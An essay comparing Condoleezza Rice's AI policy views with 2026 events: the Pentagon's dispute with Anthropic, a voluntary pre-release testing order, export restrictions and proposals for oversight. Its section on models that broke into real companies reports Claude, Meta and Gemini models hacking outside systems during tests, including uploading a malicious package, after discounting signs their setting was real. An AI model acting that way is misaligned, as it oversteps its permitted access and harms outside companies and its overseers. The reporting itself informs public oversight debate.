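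Rice could reasonably call a binding law a light touch if it covered only the frontier labs, but she would have to accept that they could not opt out. Such a law could require the labs to submit to testing and report serious incidents, while leaving thousands of smaller companies alone. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new industry of private assessors.

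## Rice's view set against the events of 2026 and rival plans

In most of her advice, Rice assumes that officials and companies want roughly the same things and will keep talking when their goals differ. In 2026 a leading AI company and the Pentagon fought in court, and AI models broke into real companies' systems during testing. Rice does not seem to have commented publicly on these events, so we can only infer her view of them from her more general statements.

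### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

For a while, Anthropic's relationship with Washington was much like the one Rice recommends. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not see these limits as a security risk at the time, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

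In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, gave Anthropic three days to change its mind or be designated a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might spy on the military or sabotage its systems. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business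 with Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon could rely on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She noted that officials now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon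 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, and Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in effect.

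Some of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon fits Rice's account of two cultures that don't speak the same language. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a Pentagon that talked about command and law and a company that talked about misuse and technical uncertainty. Each took the other's vocabulary as a sign of bad faith. But the court record suggests the two sides understood each other fairly well. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. The two sides disagreed about who should decide, and a Hoover boot camp would not have changed that.

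Rice has not said who should decide when the government and a company disagree. Her view that companies shouldn't be arms of the government gives some support to a company that refuses a contract. But given her career, she very likely doesn't think a company should decide how America fights. These two positions are compatible so long as either side can walk away. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government went much further than switching, and that part of its conduct is the hardest to reconcile with Rice's idea of a partnership.

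The government also finds it harder to drop a supplier when there are so few frontier labs. Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* that in mid-July the Air Force told big contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, then within a month told them to disregard the order for now. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout, and its senior officials argued that finding and patching holes in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without it. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the department had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The military could therefore replace Anthropic's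 models for most purposes but apparently not for some of the hardest ones. This is good evidence for Rice's premise that the government can't match the companies.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of what a model can do. It also lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The physicist Steven Koonin, a senior fellow at Hoover, described the aim in The Wall Street Journal as gaining "visibility into frontier capabilities without slowing American labs and advantaging China", which closely matches Rice's own view.

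The order is the closest Washington has come to the cooperation Rice describes, and it improves on that by letting officials test models themselves. But a month of access before each release falls well short of constant conversation, and a lab can use a model internally long before it offers it to customers. The delay also gives a company in a close race a reason to shorten the review or skip it. If a model stays at the frontier for six weeks, as Fei-Fei Li tells Rice, a 30-day review takes up most of that time.

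The word "voluntary" also means less after February. Companies that want federal contracts have seen what happened to one that said no, and may feel they can't refuse. This could make the order more effective than its text suggests. It would also make the order a poor example of partnership, because companies would be cooperating out of fear of a penalty that no law sets out.

The government's classified benchmarks also pose a problem for Rice's argument that democracies expose their mistakes. The government has good reasons to keep them secret, since a published test of whether a model can help build a weapon might help somebody build one, and companies could train their models to pass it. But reporters can't check a secret test, and in December Philip Zelikow was still calling for a more transparent review in his plan for the Hoover Institution. One remedy is to give the results to the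 congressional intelligence committees, which already oversee covert operations behind closed doors. Rice would be familiar with that arrangement as a former national security adviser.

### The export directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This time, compliance was mandatory. The government lifted the restrictions after the company added safeguards.

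The directive worked as a way of getting safeguards. Its success suggests that conversation with companies goes better when officials can also block a product's sale, something Rice rarely discusses. She could defend the directive with her own principle that Washington should "control what we can and what we must". Two models held by one American company are much easier to control than chips that smugglers can carry through several countries.

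But Rice developed that principle with China in mind, and "foreign" also covers many customers she wants American companies to win. A foreign bank that had built its software around Fable 5 learned in June that an official in Washington could take the model away. If the bank downloads an open Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. Such models were already spreading. In the weeks after the Anthropic designation, Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, counted five major Chinese releases in a month. She noted that over 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were built on Alibaba's Qwen family.

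The directive also named the products of a company that was suing the government at the time, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was a safety measure or a reprisal. Rice dislikes officials picking winners, and she ought to be at least as uneasy when they appear to single out one company for punishment. The government could reduce that suspicion by announcing in advance what kind of test result leads to controls and what a company must do to have them lifted, even if it kept the tests themselves secret. This would mean more regulation than Rice usually asks for, but companies would find it easier to accept than a surprise order.

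### AI models that broke into real companies

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

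CNN reported in August on an incident at Meta similar to Anthropic's (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. British government testers reported a further case involving Claude.

Rice predicted that Americans would learn of AI accidents, and they did. She expected outsiders to uncover them, but Anthropic reported its own incidents. This doesn't necessarily refute her argument, because a company that expects a leak has a reason to publish first. A free press can therefore have an effect even when it doesn't break the story.

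The weakness is that much depended on what each company chose to publish. Anthropic, which markets itself partly on safety, investigated its own models and drew its own conclusions. A rival that kept quiet about a similar accident would have looked safer to customers. A duty to report such accidents would remove that advantage, and it would be simple to write because whether a model entered someone else's system is a yes-or-no question.

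The government was less open about what it did with the information. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working together on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The Intercept had to sue the government for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which describe close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Reporters sometimes win such cases, which is Rice's point, but an AI accident could do its damage before a court can order the release of documents.

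These incidents were small enough to serve as the early warning Rice says she wants. But in December, the joint warning centre in Zelikow's plan was still a proposal.

### What more detailed plans would add

Rice's own institution has published a fuller plan than hers. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* calls for a "historic public-private partnership" with at least ten major issues on its agenda. It argues that national security involves much more than checking whether American products are safe, because the government must also work out what its most dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI and how to stop them. The paper proposes three circles of international cooperation: partners in a common defence, countries that produce AI, and a wider group worried about the risks. Governments would also need, "at a minimum", their own capacity to evaluate powerful open-weight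 models before anyone deploys them. (Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and run.)

Rice could accept nearly all of this. She has asked for intelligence on adversaries and for more dialogue with European democracies. The paper's main addition to her position is an independent capacity to evaluate, which would give officials findings of their own to contribute. Under the paper's plan, the government would also depend on the best private help in the world. The National Security Agency already depended on Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of the company, so a partnership on this scale would need a way to keep a dispute with one department from disrupting work with the others.

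Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, and Tantum Collins proposed an explicit exchange in *The AI Grand Bargain*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2025. Government would help the industry with energy, foreign talent and protection from spies, and companies would help government use AI for national security and manage its dangers. Rice also wants Washington to help with energy and talent, but she asks for much less in return. The bargain would restore some of the leverage that officials had when government paid for the research. Stanford accepted federal grants with conditions for decades without becoming an arm of the government, which is evidence against an objection Rice might raise, that the bargain would turn companies into arms of the government.

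A bargain needs someone to enforce it. Soon after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract that it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Duffy pointed out that if the government broke those terms, OpenAI could enforce them only by ending the contract, an option Anthropic had assumed it had too.

The CNAS report of November 2025 conflicts more directly with Rice's view, because it finds that voluntary information-sharing is not enough for the government to keep up. Both sides could cite events from the following year. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a good deal about its failures, but officials who rely on voluntary disclosure can't know what other companies have left out. Rice could answer that a large number of mandatory reports would not help an agency that had nobody to read them. That is a reason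 to start by requiring reports on a short list of serious incidents and to hire people who can investigate them.

Duffy, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants binding federal rules. She argues that setting the legal limits on AI in war and on surveillance of Americans is "a job for Congress", not for a company's terms of service. She wants lawmakers to strengthen outside oversight, investigate how the Pentagon uses AI, and make clear that the Pentagon can't turn powers meant for foreign adversaries against American companies for political reasons. Congress has begun to address the last of these. By late July, a defence spending bill contained language to stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

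Rice's usual objection to regulation barely applies to this proposal, because Duffy's rules mostly restrain the government, and Congress understands surveillance and retaliation well enough to legislate on them. Rice also has reason to know that the word "lawful" can rule out very little. She was national security adviser when President Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The administration's lawyers considered this lawful, and The New York Times revealed it to the public about four years after it began. If "all lawful uses" means whatever the government's own lawyers approve in secret, a company has some reason to ask for a narrower promise, and Congress has a better claim than the company to write it.

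In *A Realist Agenda for AI Development* (2026), the Hoover Institution's summary of his article, Koonin distinguishes rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or health care, from attempts to regulate the development of ever more capable models. He doubts that regulating development can work. An AI lab "emits no radiation, handles no controlled materials", so inspectors can't detect it as they would a nuclear weapons programme, and the adversaries who matter most will ignore an order from Washington. He warns the administration against basing its policy "on controlling something that can't be controlled".

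This weakens Rice's favourite comparison between AI and the nuclear race, though it supports her preference for innovating faster over relying on controls. She could agree with Koonin about China and still want safety testing at home. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and the American government knows where its own frontier labs are. It lacks that control over Chinese labs, but it restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after asking companies to cooperate voluntarily.
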